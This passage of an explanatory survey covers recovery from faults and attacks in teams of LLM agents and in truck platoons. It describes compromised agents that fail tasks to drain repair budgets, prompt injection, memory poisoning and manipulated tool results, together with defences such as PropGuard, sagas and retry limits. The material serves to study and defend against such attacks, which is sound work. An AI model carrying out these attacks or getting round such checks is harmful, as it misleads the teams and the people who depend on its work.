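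The evidence for rechecking permissions comes from separate scripted tests, in which no language model chose the steps. Ma and colleagues changed or withdrew the permission after the plan was approved, or made the permission service unavailable. The version of ARGUS that checked current permissions rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated ones. A version that rechecked the data but not the permissions rejected none of them. Both versions let legitimate recoveries proceed.

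Kaer and ARGUS address different weaknesses, and an invoice team could use both. Kaer would keep the reader's instructions out of the new plan, and ARGUS would stop any payment that lacked a valid check, whoever proposed it. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Endless replanning

A compromised member can also keep the orchestrator replanning by failing every subtask it receives, which uses up time and money and delays the actual work.

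Some agent software can get stuck like this without an attacker. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly steps without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, and 17 of the loops retried a failed step. The true number could be higher, because the search can find only loops visible in the code.

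A retry limit has to cover new plans as well as attempts within each plan. Suppose the reader may try each subtask ten times, but the orchestrator makes a new plan whenever the reader gives up. If the number of new plans is unlimited, the reader's limit does not cap the total, because every plan gives it ten more attempts. With a limit of five plans, the reader stops after at most 50 attempts.

Kaer lets the orchestrator request repairs for only a fixed number of failures per task. Once the orchestrator reaches this limit, the task ends without a result. None of the 14 attack goals in Cintra tests this limit.

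*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of tokens an agent can use. Each subtask receives one allowance, which the agent can't renew by retrying, replanning or changing its name. If a subtask fails, it can draw on a separate recovery pool, which the whole run shares and nobody can refill. Each run also has a limited number of recovery attempts. An agent that keeps getting the same error needs new evidence, or confirmation that a retry is safe, before it can try again. The system won't repeat an action if nobody can tell whether the earlier attempt took effect.

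In tests with false timeout errors, agents completed 55% of tasks with the recovery pool and 31% without it. At the highest attack level, four false errors per task, the whole system used 207,200 tokens per task, only 5.1% less than the 218,300 used by agents without these limits. A test with so few errors provides little evidence about an attacker who never stops. The limit on total use matters most against such an attacker, and Chen and colleagues derive it from their accounting rules, assuming that the software that counts tokens is sound.

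Limits on repair do not fully protect availability. A compromised member can keep failing until the repair budget runs out and the task ends without a result. If all members share one budget, the compromised member can also use up the repairs that sound members need.

A designer could reduce this problem by also limiting how many repairs each member can trigger. If the task allows $B$ repairs and each member can trigger at most $c$, then $f$ compromised members leave at least $B - fc$ for the others. With six repairs in total and two per member, one compromised member leaves at least four. The orchestrator should count a repair against the member that failed, even if it then gives that member a different subtask.

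The total number of repairs allowed can often be small, because repeated repairs soon stop helping. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5% after three attempts and 97% after five. If the cause persists, as it often did in Kaer's failed runs, further attempts only produce the same report. When the invoice team runs out of repairs, the payment software should keep the unpaid invoices on hold, so that reaching the limit can't release any money.

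## Undoing what the faulty member has already done

A new plan can exclude the reader agent from future work, but the agent's three wrong account numbers remain in the stored records. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents responded to a problem in 34 of 95 cases, usually by retrying or replanning. Four of these responses removed part of the error from the team's working data, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the problem recurred in another form.

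### Finding everything that came from the bad output

To undo the damage, the team has to know how far the error has travelled. The contaminated set contains the bad outputs and everything that any member derived from them, directly or through other results. If $B$ is the set of bad outputs, and $b \leadsto x$ means that $x$ is $b$ itself or that a chain of steps leads from $b$ to $x$, the set is

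$$C(B) = \{x : b \leadsto x \text{ for some } b \in B\}$$

After tracing a failure back to the faulty member, the team searches forwards from that member's output for anything derived from it. This search works only if the team recorded, as it went along, the inputs each stored item came from, which member produced it and when.

The size of the contaminated set depends on how finely the log tracks origins. Suppose the reader wrote all 40 invoice records to one file. If the log tracks origins by file, the set includes all 40 records and every total calculated from them. If it tracks each field separately, the set includes only three account numbers and whatever used them. It excludes the total amount due, which is calculated without account numbers.

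Language models make it harder to tell which records an error has affected. An agent that has read a bad record may carry the error into anything it writes later, so the cautious approach is to mark all its later output in the log as suspect. Deleting a wrong record also doesn't delete a summary that another agent wrote from it, and a search for affected records will miss that summary if nobody recorded its sources. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep data between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn about deleted records that survive in derived copies. The 435 works they coded focus more on storing and retrieving data than on governing or recovering it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

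An item in the contaminated set is suspect but may still be correct. For example, the scheduler chose its payment dates from records with wrong account numbers, but the dates may be fine. If these items are quick to check, the team can check them and keep the correct ones.

### Which effects can be undone

| Effect | In the office | In the warehouse | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasable | A wrong account number in a stored record | A wrong shelf number in the task list | Restore the earlier version |
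| Compensable | A payment to the wrong account | A parcel on the wrong shelf | Ask for the money back, or fetch the parcel |
| Irreversible | A confidential report that an outsider has read | A crushed parcel | Tell the people affected and limit further harm |

An effect can move down this table while the team is still investigating. The scheduler can delete a scheduled payment until the payment date. Once the money has left, the bank may be able to get it back, but once the attacker has withdrawn it, probably nobody can. The team should therefore start with the effects closest to becoming irreversible, whatever their order in the plan.

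Compensation rarely restores the earlier situation exactly. Even if the bank returns the money, the supplier still gets paid late and the bank may charge a fee. The compensating action can also fail.

When the task allows it, holding actions back avoids the need to undo them. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a 2026 system that queues outgoing actions and checks the whole workflow before releasing any of them.

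### Going back to a saved state

Rollback is the simplest remedy for effects that can be erased, but the latest checkpoint often already contains the error. Suppose a run has 100 steps with a checkpoint after every tenth. An error enters at step 18 and is detected at step 85, which is close to the medians that Wang and colleagues measured. The seven checkpoints from step 20 to step 80 all contain the error, so the team has to return to step 10. It can do that only if it still has that checkpoint, and some agent software deletes old checkpoints after a while.

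Restoring an earlier state doesn't help if the plan itself was wrong. By the same study's estimate, restoring an agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

When several members save their states separately, the saved states, or checkpoints, must also be consistent with one another. A set of checkpoints is consistent if, for every event it includes, it also includes the earlier events that led to it. For example, if the scheduler's checkpoint contains records from the reader, the reader's checkpoint must show that the reader sent them.

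One member's rollback can therefore force others back too:

1. The reader saves its state at 9:00, sends records to the scheduler at 9:05 and fails at 9:15. The team restores the reader to 9:00.
2. The scheduler's latest checkpoint, from 9:10, contains records that the restored reader has not yet sent. The scheduler has to return to its previous checkpoint, from 8:55.
3. At 8:58, the scheduler had sent the reader a list of urgent suppliers. The reader's 9:00 checkpoint contains this list, but the restored scheduler has not yet sent it, so the reader has to go back further still.

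With unlucky timing, this continues until both are back at the start. Ordinary software that always produces the same output could send the same records again, and the mismatch would be harmless, but a language model may produce different records.

The team can avoid the chain by saving all its members' states together when no message is in transit. A team that works strictly in sequence can do this at the end of each subtask.

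### Cleaning the source and replaying what followed

Restoring the whole team also discards good work. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects the source of an error and redoes only what came after it. The method covers attacks on teams of LLM agents through hidden instructions in a prompt, false entries in an agent's memory, and manipulated tool results.

The method treats a conversation as a graph. Each point is one agent's state in one round of discussion, and links run to the same agent's next state and to every agent that used its messages. After the discussion, PropGuard works through these steps:

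1. A small neural network gives every point a risk score based only on what the agent said, which takes little computing.
2. Starting from the three riskiest points, a language model called the inspector explores the graph one neighbour at a time. It reads the messages, memory and tool results at each point and decides where to look next or when to stop.
3. Another model judges which of the points found are harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself.
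4. A harmful point with no harmful point leading to it counts as a source.
5. PropGuard repairs each source, for example by removing an instruction, cleaning the memory or running the tool again.
6. Every agent downstream of a repaired source then repeats its work in the original order, using the corrected inputs.

The researchers tested PropGuard on teams with four communication structures and five sets of attacks. Without a defence, the attacks compromised between 23.3% and 56.3% of the agents. With PropGuard, they compromised between 5.0% and 21.0%.

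To isolate the value of repair, Yan and colleagues cut off the suspect parts instead of repairing them and kept the rest of the method the same. The table shows the share of tasks on which teams with randomly chosen links withstood the attack.

| Attack | No defence | Cutting off | Repair and replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Manipulated tools | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
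| False memories | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Repair did better in all three tests, probably because cutting off an agent also removes its useful contributions. But all the percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks per test and a lead of only four to six tasks. The agents also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the inspector learned from simulated attacks whose true spread was known.

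A wrong accusation does less damage here than it would if the team expelled the suspect. In one published case, the risk scores flagged only honest agents that the attackers had influenced. The inspector traced the false memories to all the real sources but also blamed one innocent agent. That agent only had to write its answer again, and the team reached the right result.

Replay may save less work than the description suggests. In another case, eight agents discussed a multiple-choice question, and one of the three attackers sent its messages to all seven others. After one round, every agent was downstream of an attacker, so the replay covered the whole team from the second round on. Replay should save more work in a team like the invoice team, where each agent receives only what its subtask needs.

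The procedure repairs messages, memories and answers, but it has no step for reversing actions outside the team. Replay could add to the damage. If a downstream agent had sent a payment, repeating its work with live tools would send another. The replay software should therefore return the recorded results of past payments or use a simulated bank.

### When the restored state no longer fits its surroundings

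The same danger exists whenever an agent resumes from a checkpoint, because the world outside the agent isn't restored with it. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that save and restore agents' work. They ran 347 tasks on each system, for a total of 1,735 runs, then restored a random checkpoint from each run and looked for mismatches that could affect the task.

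| Mismatch | What it could mean for the invoice team | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out data that the work needs | The agent's progress comes back, but the file of records doesn't | 67.2% |
| Saved parts come from different moments | The notes say "accounts checked", but the file predates the correction | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A supplier has closed the account since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
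| A repeated step turns out differently | A manager's approval of the first schedule now covers another one | 67.7% |
| The agent has lost the record of an outside effect | The payer sees a payment as due that has already gone out | 2.3% |

A run counts as a hazard if the mismatch involved something that could change the outcome, whether or not any harm followed. The results can be serious. In demonstrations on three of the systems, an agent released malicious code as verified, set up mail forwarding on the wrong mailbox, and paid an invoice twice on one approval. In each case the software had restored exactly what it had saved.

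The 2.3% figure for lost records is weak evidence about offices, because most of the test tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated environments. A team that sends money and email all day has many more chances to lose track of an outside effect.

Larger checkpoints solve part of the problem. E2B saves an entire virtual machine at once, including files, memory and running programs, and had neither of the first two mismatches in the table. Hermes and Cline, which could restore the files and the conversation to different moments, mixed parts saved at different moments in 70% of their runs. But even a complete copy of the agents' computer doesn't include the bank's records, so restoring it doesn't undo changes to them.

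Changing whether an agent pays first or saves a record of the payment first doesn't close this gap either. Wu and colleagues built 96 test workflows with payments, messages and changes to resources, and caused a failure between the two steps. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, usually because the restored agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, usually because the restored agent skipped an action that had never happened. The agents therefore need help from the outside service, such as a way to recognise duplicates. Every failure came at the worst possible moment, so these results don't measure how often the problem would arise by chance.

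Vague wording in the saved state also causes problems. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning depends on when the agent reads them. If the scheduler saves "pay next Friday" and resumes a week later, it will pay a week late. Saving the actual date would avoid this error.

### Sagas: a way back for every step

Database researchers worked on this problem long before LLM agents existed. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long process into steps $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$ and gives each step a compensating step $C_i$. Each step takes effect at once, without waiting for the others. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs

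$$C_{j-1},\ C_{j-2},\ \dots,\ C_1$$

Undoing steps in reverse order matters because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If a travel agent books a train and then a hotel but fails to book a flight, it cancels the hotel and then the train. In the invoice team, deleting the payment record before recalling the money would also delete the transaction number that the bank needs.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to teams of LLM agents. Their system keeps three kinds of information:

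- the data the task is about, such as bookings, with saved versions
- a log of every operation, with its inputs, outputs, status, the model's reasons, and the compensating action along with what that action requires
- the dependencies between operations and the conditions attached to them

When an operation fails, SagaLLM traces dependencies to find which other operations need compensating, whereas a plain saga would reverse every earlier step. For example, if one of 40 supplier payments fails, the team doesn't have to recall the other 39.

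Chang and Geng argue that a language model can't reliably check its own work, so separate agents check the results at critical points, each with only a small amount of context. They base this argument partly on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern formal proofs and don't settle the question. The experiments they cite on models' self-correction support it better.

The SagaLLM paper tests its system on planning problems, such as a Thanksgiving dinner where the turkey has to be in the oven by 2 p.m. and somebody has to watch it, and a wedding where a traffic alert disrupts one guest's errands. It reports that SagaLLM kept plans consistent, enforced constraints and adapted to disruptions significantly better than language models working alone. These problems are a good test of whether a system tracks dependencies, but weaker evidence that it can reverse a real payment, which needs a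 bank's cooperation.

Sagas also let others act on a step's result before the team reverses it, because each step takes effect immediately. If the reporter has already sent management a cash forecast that includes a wrong payment, recalling the money doesn't correct the forecast.

A saga also starts undoing its steps only when one fails, and the reader's step was counted as a success. Once a check against the register finds the wrong accounts, the orchestrator has to mark that step as failed and reverse the later steps that used its output.

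The compensating steps need protection too. If a compromised member can decide how to undo its own work, it may send a "refund" to its own account. The designer should write these steps in advance and have other software carry them out.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

The saga formula runs $C_{j-1}$ first and leaves out $C_j$, on the assumption that a failed step had no effect. A payment that times out breaks this assumption, because the bank may have paid even though its reply never arrived.

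A blind retry can then pay the invoice twice. Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks that measured this risk. In UndoBench, a simple retry after a lost confirmation duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated a request that was still in progress or had been delivered twice in 56% to 74% of episodes.

A safer procedure is to find out first:

1. The payer records that the outcome is unknown and doesn't treat the payment as failed.
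2. It asks the bank about the payment, using the identifier of the original request.
3. If the bank has paid, the payer saves the transaction number and moves on.
4. If the bank has rejected the request, the payer can send it again.
5. If the bank has no trace of the request or is still processing it, the payer waits and asks again.

A payment may still go through when the bank has no record of the request, because the request may arrive later. Resending it is safe only if the bank recognises the request's identifier and ignores the duplicate. In LIMBO, attaching an identifier to every request cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. If a bank offers neither a way to check whether a payment went through nor protection against duplicates, the payment should wait for a person to review it.

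Ordinary code, not the agent, should create the identifier, for example by combining the invoice number with a payment number, as in "invoice 7, payment 2". If the identifier were only the invoice number, the bank might ignore a corrected payment as a duplicate after the first payment went to the wrong account. Only an approved correction should be able to raise the payment number.

### Recovering the three invoices

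Suppose the team compares all 40 records with the register and finds wrong account numbers for invoices 7, 19 and 33. The payer has already sent $5,000 for invoice 7. Invoice 19 is scheduled for payment on Friday, and invoice 33 has been recorded but not scheduled. The orchestrator has paused all payments.

The team should first ask the bank to recall the $5,000. If that request times out, the team should check with the bank, as it would for a payment.

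To find out what else needs to change, the team can correct the account numbers in the three records, replay the later steps against a simulated bank, and compare the replayed payments with the real ones. Payments that appear in both lists were right and stay as they are. The team then compensates for any payments that appear only in the real list and sends any that appear only in the replay.

| | Invoice 7: paid | Invoice 19: scheduled | Invoice 33: only read |
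|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | The account number and the status "settled" | The account number and the schedule entry | The account number |
| Compensate | Recall the $5,000 | Cancel the order if the bank already has it | Nothing |
| Recompute | A new payment to the registered account | A new schedule entry | A schedule entry |
| Report | To the bank, the supplier and the management | To the supplier, if the payment will be late | In the internal log |

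The record of the wrong payment must stay. The invoice becomes unsettled again, but the $5,000 did leave the account. If the team restored its accounts to a checkpoint from before the payment, it would lose the transaction number it needs for the recall, and its books would no longer match the bank's.

The reporter also has to recompute anything that listed invoice 7 as settled and send corrections to everyone who received it. Invoice 19 would have needed more work if the scheduler had already told the supplier to expect the money on Friday.

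The register can confirm the accounts on the other 37 invoices but not the amounts. If an attacker controlled the reader, payments therefore have to stay on hold until another agent has reread all 40 documents.

If the bank can't recover the money, the company will normally still owe the supplier $5,000, bringing the total cost of the invoice to $10,000. The team can still complete its plan and pay all 40 suppliers, but the accounts have to show both payments, the loss, and any claim against an insurer or the bank. The company also can't take back anything the reader sent to outsiders, and may have to tell the suppliers whose details were included.

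## Handing control to a person and readmitting the member

Once the group has repaired its plan and undone the damage, a person, such as a truck driver or an accounts clerk, often has to take over the faulty member's work. People handle unfamiliar problems well, but they make poor emergency backups because they need time to notice a problem, understand it and act.

### Why a driver can't be the backup at a short gap

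Before its road demonstration in 2021, the ENSEMBLE project had to estimate how quickly a driver could respond if a following truck failed to brake automatically. Pezzano and colleagues allow 1.8 seconds from the moment the truck ahead starts to brake:

- 0.40 seconds for the truck ahead to reach its full deceleration
- 0.45 seconds for the driver to realise that something is wrong
- 0.95 seconds for the driver to react

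These figures are for trained test drivers who have to stay alert for only about three hours. An ordinary driver at the end of a night shift will probably need longer.

Suppose two trucks are driving at 22.2 m/s and the one ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s². The follower's automatic braking fails, and its driver brakes at 5 m/s² after 1.8 seconds.

1. During the 1.8 seconds, the gap shrinks by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3.5 \times 1.8^2 = 5.7$ metres. The follower is then 6.3 m/s faster than the truck ahead.
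2. The follower now brakes 1.5 m/s² harder than the truck ahead, so it takes 4.2 seconds to match its speed. The gap shrinks by another $6.3^2 / (2 \times 1.5) = 13.2$ metres.

The follower loses about 19 metres in total. At this speed, a time gap of 1.4 seconds is 31 metres, which leaves 12 metres to spare. A time gap of 0.3 seconds is only 6.7 metres, so the follower hits the truck ahead just after the follower's driver starts to brake, with a speed difference of about 6 m/s.

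This calculation slightly overstates the distance lost, because in it the truck ahead brakes at full force immediately. If the braking builds up evenly over 0.4 seconds, the follower loses 15 metres, which is still more than twice the short gap.

Even the longer gap is too short if the trucks brake harder. If both brake at 5 m/s² until they stop, the follower travels $22.2 \times 1.8 = 40$ metres farther than the leader. For any such equal braking, the time gap must be at least as long as the driver's response time, but here the gap is 1.4 seconds and the response time is 1.8. Pezzano and colleagues therefore also rely on automatic emergency braking, which they assume is active in every truck.

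### Why ENSEMBLE changed its design

The project originally planned to keep drivers responsible at a time gap of 0.8 seconds. According to *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary safety analysis rated this design ASIL D, the strictest rating in the car industry's safety standard. A failure is rated D if it could kill, if it can happen in everyday driving, and if fewer than 90% of drivers could prevent the harm.

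In the worked case, a 0.8-second gap is 18 metres. The follower would lose 15 to 19 metres, so whether it hit the leader would depend on how quickly the leader's braking built up.

An ASIL D system needs highly reliable technology, which was not ready for a design meant to reach the road soon. The project had two other problems. To calculate a safe gap, each truck had to know its own braking performance and that of the truck ahead. It also had to locate the truck it was communicating with precisely enough to tell which lane that truck was in.

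The project therefore replaced its original levels with two functions:

| | Platooning Support Function | Platooning Autonomous Function |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives the following trucks | A driver, with automatic control of speed and distance | The system, with no driver needed |
| Smallest time gap | 1.4 to 1.6 s, depending on the brand | 0.3 s, in dry weather |
| What happens after a failure | The driver takes over | The system has to cope by itself |
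| Status | Demonstrated on public roads | Specified on paper only |

The support function never brakes harder than 3.5 m/s². If avoiding a collision takes more than that, it warns the driver.

The safety analyses by Pezzano and colleagues show how much responsibility moves to the machine when the driver leaves. For the support function, they examined 43 combinations of a malfunction and a driving situation. Only two were safety-critical, rated A and B, and both involved unnecessary braking, which could cause a vehicle behind the platoon to run into it. For the driverless function, they examined 208 combinations and set 16 safety goals, ten of them at level D.

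The mild ratings for the support function rest partly on generous assumptions. For example, the analysis counts a failure as controllable if the driver can avoid a crash by braking at less than 8 m/s². It also assumes that some trucks can brake at no more than 5 m/s².

Once a driverless following truck has reached a safe state, a person can collect it or, where the connection allows, operate it remotely.

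### How long drivers take to respond

*Driver Response Times when Resuming Manual Control from Highly Automated Driving* (Zhang, Wilschut and colleagues, 2017) tested 22 professional truck drivers in a platooning simulator. Before each non-urgent request to take over, the drivers watched the road, used a tablet or kept their eyes closed.

Drivers who had been using the tablet or had their eyes closed took significantly longer to take over than those watching the road, and their times varied more. Getting physically ready to drive took most of the time, so a louder warning to help drivers notice the request would save little. A fixed holder for the tablet might save more.

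Drivers typically take 2 to 3.5 seconds to respond in urgent situations. In the worked case, even the 1.4-second gap is enough only if the driver brakes within about 2.3 seconds.

In a later thesis, Zhang warns against designing for the average response time, because the slowest responses are the most likely to end in an accident. This matters even more in a platoon, where several drivers may have to take over at once. If each driver has a 95% chance of responding in time and their responses are independent, the chance that all six followers in a seven-truck platoon do so is only 74%. Pressing drivers to respond faster may not help, since Zhang cites several experiments in which those who took longer drove better afterwards.

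Better information does not necessarily prevent crashes. Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, had 50 people supervise a simulated vehicle travelling 10 metres behind another at 80 km/h, a time gap of 0.45 seconds. When the vehicle ahead braked, the platoon connection ended and the participants had to respond themselves. In half the trials, a display showed the distance and whether the platoon was connected.

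| Braking by the vehicle ahead | Collisions with the display | Collisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 38.8% | 20.0% |
| 4 m/s² | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| 6 m/s² | 32.7% | 18.0% |

The experiment shows that many people could not cope at this distance, with or without the display. The difference between the two columns was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the display caused crashes.

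Without the display, drivers intervened 80% more often before the emergency, while the platoon was still working normally. Hager and colleagues consider the calmer supervision with the display an improvement, because needless braking disturbs the vehicles behind. But some of the extra interventions may have left drivers more room when the vehicle ahead braked, which could explain the lower collision rates without the display.

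The display had no significant effect on reaction times. But this comparison included only trials in which the driver was at least 2 seconds behind when the braking started, more than four times the platoon's gap. It therefore provides little evidence about reactions at 10 metres.

### Widening the gap before the handover

It is safer for the automation to create a gap that a person can manage before it hands over control. Willemsen, Stuiver and Hogema tested this in *Transition of Control* with a "virtual tow bar", which steers a vehicle and controls its speed so that it follows very closely behind another. When the driver presses a button or touches the brake, the system widens the gap over 10 or 15 seconds. It then plays a sound as it returns control, in some runs after a five-second countdown.

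Widening the gap from 0.3 to 1.4 seconds at 22.2 m/s adds 24 metres to the following distance. To do this in 10 seconds, the follower has to average 2.4 m/s slower than the truck ahead. The automation must keep working safely throughout, so this procedure suits a planned handover or a fault that leaves a working fallback mode, but not a brake failure.

Drivers also need time to readjust after they regain control. When the vehicle ahead braked shortly after the handover, participants in the tow bar study reacted more slowly than after driving manually. They turned the wheel further than usual in the first three seconds. The researchers draw no statistical conclusions because the study had only 16 participants. All the handovers were voluntary, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a sudden failure.

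Drivers can also get used to a short gap. In a simulator, drivers followed at an average time gap of 2.7 seconds before spending 33 km at 0.3 seconds, and at 2.1 seconds once they were driving themselves again. They took about 10 km to return to their earlier distance. Drivers who had steered manually throughout showed no such drop.

Willemsen and her colleagues suggest making automatic emergency braking more sensitive for a short time after the handover, although this would cause more false alarms. The system could also warn drivers who follow too closely during the first 10 km.

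### Inferring the driver's state from the last vehicle

A driver who takes over in the middle of a platoon affects every vehicle behind. If the driver is distracted, those vehicles may need more room. *Fault Detection and Human Intervention in Vehicle Platooning* (Mafi and Pirani, 2025) proposes a way to tell whether the driver is distracted by observing only the last vehicle.

When a vehicle loses its link to the one ahead, its driver takes over and slows down. Each vehicle behind reacts to the one in front of it, so the change in speed travels down the line. How it arrives at the end depends on where it started and how the driver behaved. The method works in four steps:

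1. Engineers prepare a model for every combination of fault location and driver state. Ten vehicles and two states, attentive and distracted, give 20 models.
2. After a fault, each model predicts how the last vehicle will move.
3. A computer compares each prediction with the measured movement.
4. It selects the model with the lowest error score, which identifies both the vehicle and the driver's state.

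If $\varepsilon(t)$ is a model's prediction error and $t_f$ is the time of the fault, its score is

$$J(t) = \alpha\,\varepsilon(t)^2 + \beta \int_{t_f}^{t} e^{-\lambda (t-\tau)}\,\varepsilon(\tau)^2\,d\tau$$

The first term covers the current error. The second adds up past errors and gives older ones less weight. A larger $\beta$ makes the choice steadier but slower to change.

The two driver models differ in how strongly and how quickly they respond to a change in speed. The attentive driver responds after 0.324 seconds and the distracted one after 0.512 seconds. These delays describe a person who is already driving. The method assumes the driver takes control the moment the link fails, so it leaves out the seconds a real driver would need to take over.

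Mafi and Pirani simulated ten cars. The link between the third and fourth cars failed, and a distracted driver took over. The method found the right combination during acceleration, steady driving and braking, although its first answer in one braking test was briefly wrong.

Matching a simulated driver to one of two prepared models is much easier than judging a real person, who may fit neither. The score also starts at the time of the fault, which only the affected vehicle detects directly. Mafi and Pirani leave deliberate attacks to future work, and a compromised last vehicle could report false movements.

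### What a person needs to take over from agents

In the invoice team, the person who takes over may be a clerk who has not followed the agents' work. The tow bar's approach carries over well: the payment software should first hold all payments, and then call the clerk. The handover succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

where the last term is the time until the first action that nobody can undo.

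Suppose the software can't hold payments that are already at the bank, and the bank will send them at 5 p.m. The alarm comes at 4 p.m., and the clerk notices it 15 minutes later. Checking each invoice takes 3 minutes, and canceling the wrong payments takes another 10 minutes in total. Checking all 40 invoices first would mean finishing at 6:25 p.m. If only eight are due that day, the clerk can check those and finish by 4:49. The handover should therefore list pending actions by deadline, not in the order the agents worked.

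| What the clerk needs | Example from the invoice team |
|---|---|
| Completed actions | $5,000 has gone to the wrong account for invoice 7, with the bank's transaction number |
| Pending actions | The payment for invoice 19 goes out on Friday unless somebody cancels it |
| Unknown outcomes | The bank has not confirmed the request to recall the $5,000 |
| Doubtful results | Three account numbers, next to the original invoices and the register, and 40 amounts that nobody has rechecked |
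| Who can act | The reader has no access, the payer can't send money, and only the clerk can release payments |

Ordinary code should compile this list from the orchestrator's stored records and the bank's data. A summary written by a language model would be easier to read, but it could repeat an agent's false claim that a payment had succeeded. If the team uses a summary anyway, each statement in it should link to the original record.

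Only one party should be able to pay at any time. If the clerk pays an invoice by hand while the payer's order is still pending, the supplier may get the money twice. The tow bar study avoided similar confusion by always handing over steering and speed together. Likewise, the payment software should withdraw the payer's permission in the same step that gives it to the clerk.

Approving a plan is easier than taking over, but it can give a false sense of control. Magentic-UI has the user approve each new plan, but a plan to pay 40 invoices looks reasonable to somebody who can't see that three of the account numbers are wrong. Frequent contact helps because the person has less to catch up on, which is one advantage of the common practice of letting agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

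A person also can't investigate every alarm. In the earlier example of 4,000 invoices, false alarms would require a clerk to check more than 550 sound ones. At 3 minutes each, that would take over 27 hours, and the clerk would probably soon start approving flagged invoices without looking. The team should reserve human review for large or irreversible payments and use code to check the rest against the register.

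When the clerk hands the work back, the orchestrator has to reload the records before any agent continues. Otherwise it may plan from an old version that lacks the clerk's corrections and payments.

### Reporting a vehicle and revoking its certificates

A platoon can exclude a suspect truck without outside help, but the truck could then join another platoon that has no record of the problem. Vehicles sign their radio messages with secret keys, and an authority issues certificates confirming that the keys belong to approved vehicles. If the authority revokes a vehicle's certificates, other vehicles should ignore its messages.

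The process usually starts with a misbehaviour report. When a truck receives a message that contradicts its radar, it stores the signed message with its own measurements and sends both to a central authority when it next has a connection. The signature shows which certificate was used to sign the message. But the radar reading comes only from the reporting truck, and a compromised truck could invent one to get a properly working truck excluded.

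The authority can reduce this risk by waiting for reports from several vehicles. If at most $f$ reporters are compromised, any $f+1$ different reporters include at least one that is honest, though its radar can still be faulty.

Counting reporters is difficult because vehicles change certificates often to prevent tracking. In the system designed for the United States, a vehicle has at least 20 valid certificates each week, so a single attacker could pose as 20 witnesses. The authority therefore needs a way to tell when certificates belong to the same vehicle. The American design divides the information needed for this between separate organisations so that none can track vehicles alone.

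Frequent changes also complicate revocation. Three years of certificates at 20 a week come to 3,120 for each vehicle, too many to list one by one. The American system instead publishes a secret number, or seed, from each of two organisations. Receivers can calculate the identifiers of all the vehicle's remaining certificates from these seeds. Each week's seed comes from the one before:

$$s_{i+1} = H(s_i)$$

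$H$ is a hash function that is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone with this week's seeds can recognise the vehicle from now on, but can't work out which certificates it used earlier, so its past journeys stay private.

An authority can also stop issuing new certificates. This avoids a revocation list, but a truck that has already downloaded three months' worth can go on signing valid messages until they run out.

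Both methods are far too slow to protect the platoon in which the fault occurs, because the authority has to collect reports, reach a decision and distribute it. Revocation instead protects the vehicles that meet the truck later.

Revocation can also do harm if the truck has only a defect. Without valid certificates, a truck with a broken speed sensor can't send a warning that other vehicles will trust when it brakes hard. If its keys are safe, barring it from platoons until somebody repairs the sensor would be a better response.

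Agents have credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. Disabling an agent's account may not end its access immediately, because some services accept a token until it expires, perhaps an hour later. The operator also has to cancel any credentials that the agent created or gave to other agents.

### When a member may return

Before a member returns, somebody has to find and remove the cause of the fault. A week without errors is not enough, because a loose connection may work well until something jolts it. If an attacker controlled the member, the operator should reinstall its software from a trusted copy before issuing new keys, because the attacker could steal any keys issued before the reinstall.

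The usual procedure for joining a platoon is not designed for readmitting a truck after a fault. In the ENSEMBLE procedure that Willemsen and colleagues describe, a truck sends a radio request to the truck ahead, and the system accepts or refuses it without asking a driver. The software therefore has to keep out a truck whose repair nobody has confirmed. In the plans for driverless followers, only a truck with a driver can join on the motorway, while driverless trucks join a stationary platoon at a depot. A driverless truck that has stopped on the hard shoulder would probably need a driver or a tow before it could rejoin.

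The next step is a trial period in which the member works but nobody relies on it. A truck on trial can drive second to last in the platoon, while the last truck keeps the full ACC distance and follows using only its own radar. The last truck can then compare the messages it receives with what it measures, and wrong messages won't put it in danger. The others should not count the truck on trial in any vote.

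The length of the trial depends on how often the fault would show itself. Let $q$ be the chance that the truck is still faulty and $d$ the chance that a faulty truck reveals the problem on any one trip. After $n$ trips without a problem, the chance that it is still faulty is

$$q_n = \frac{q(1-d)^n}{q(1-d)^n + 1 - q}$$

This assumes that a sound truck never causes an alarm. Starting from $q = 50\%$, bringing the chance that the truck is still faulty below 1% takes seven clean trips if the fault appears on half of all trips, and 44 if it appears on one trip in ten.

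If healthy trucks do cause alarms, requiring a perfect record would keep them out too. In the earlier example with dirt on the radar, a healthy truck raised four or five false alarms an hour, so it would have only about a 1% chance of going an hour without one. The platoon should instead compare the returning truck's alarm rate with that of healthy trucks on the same road.

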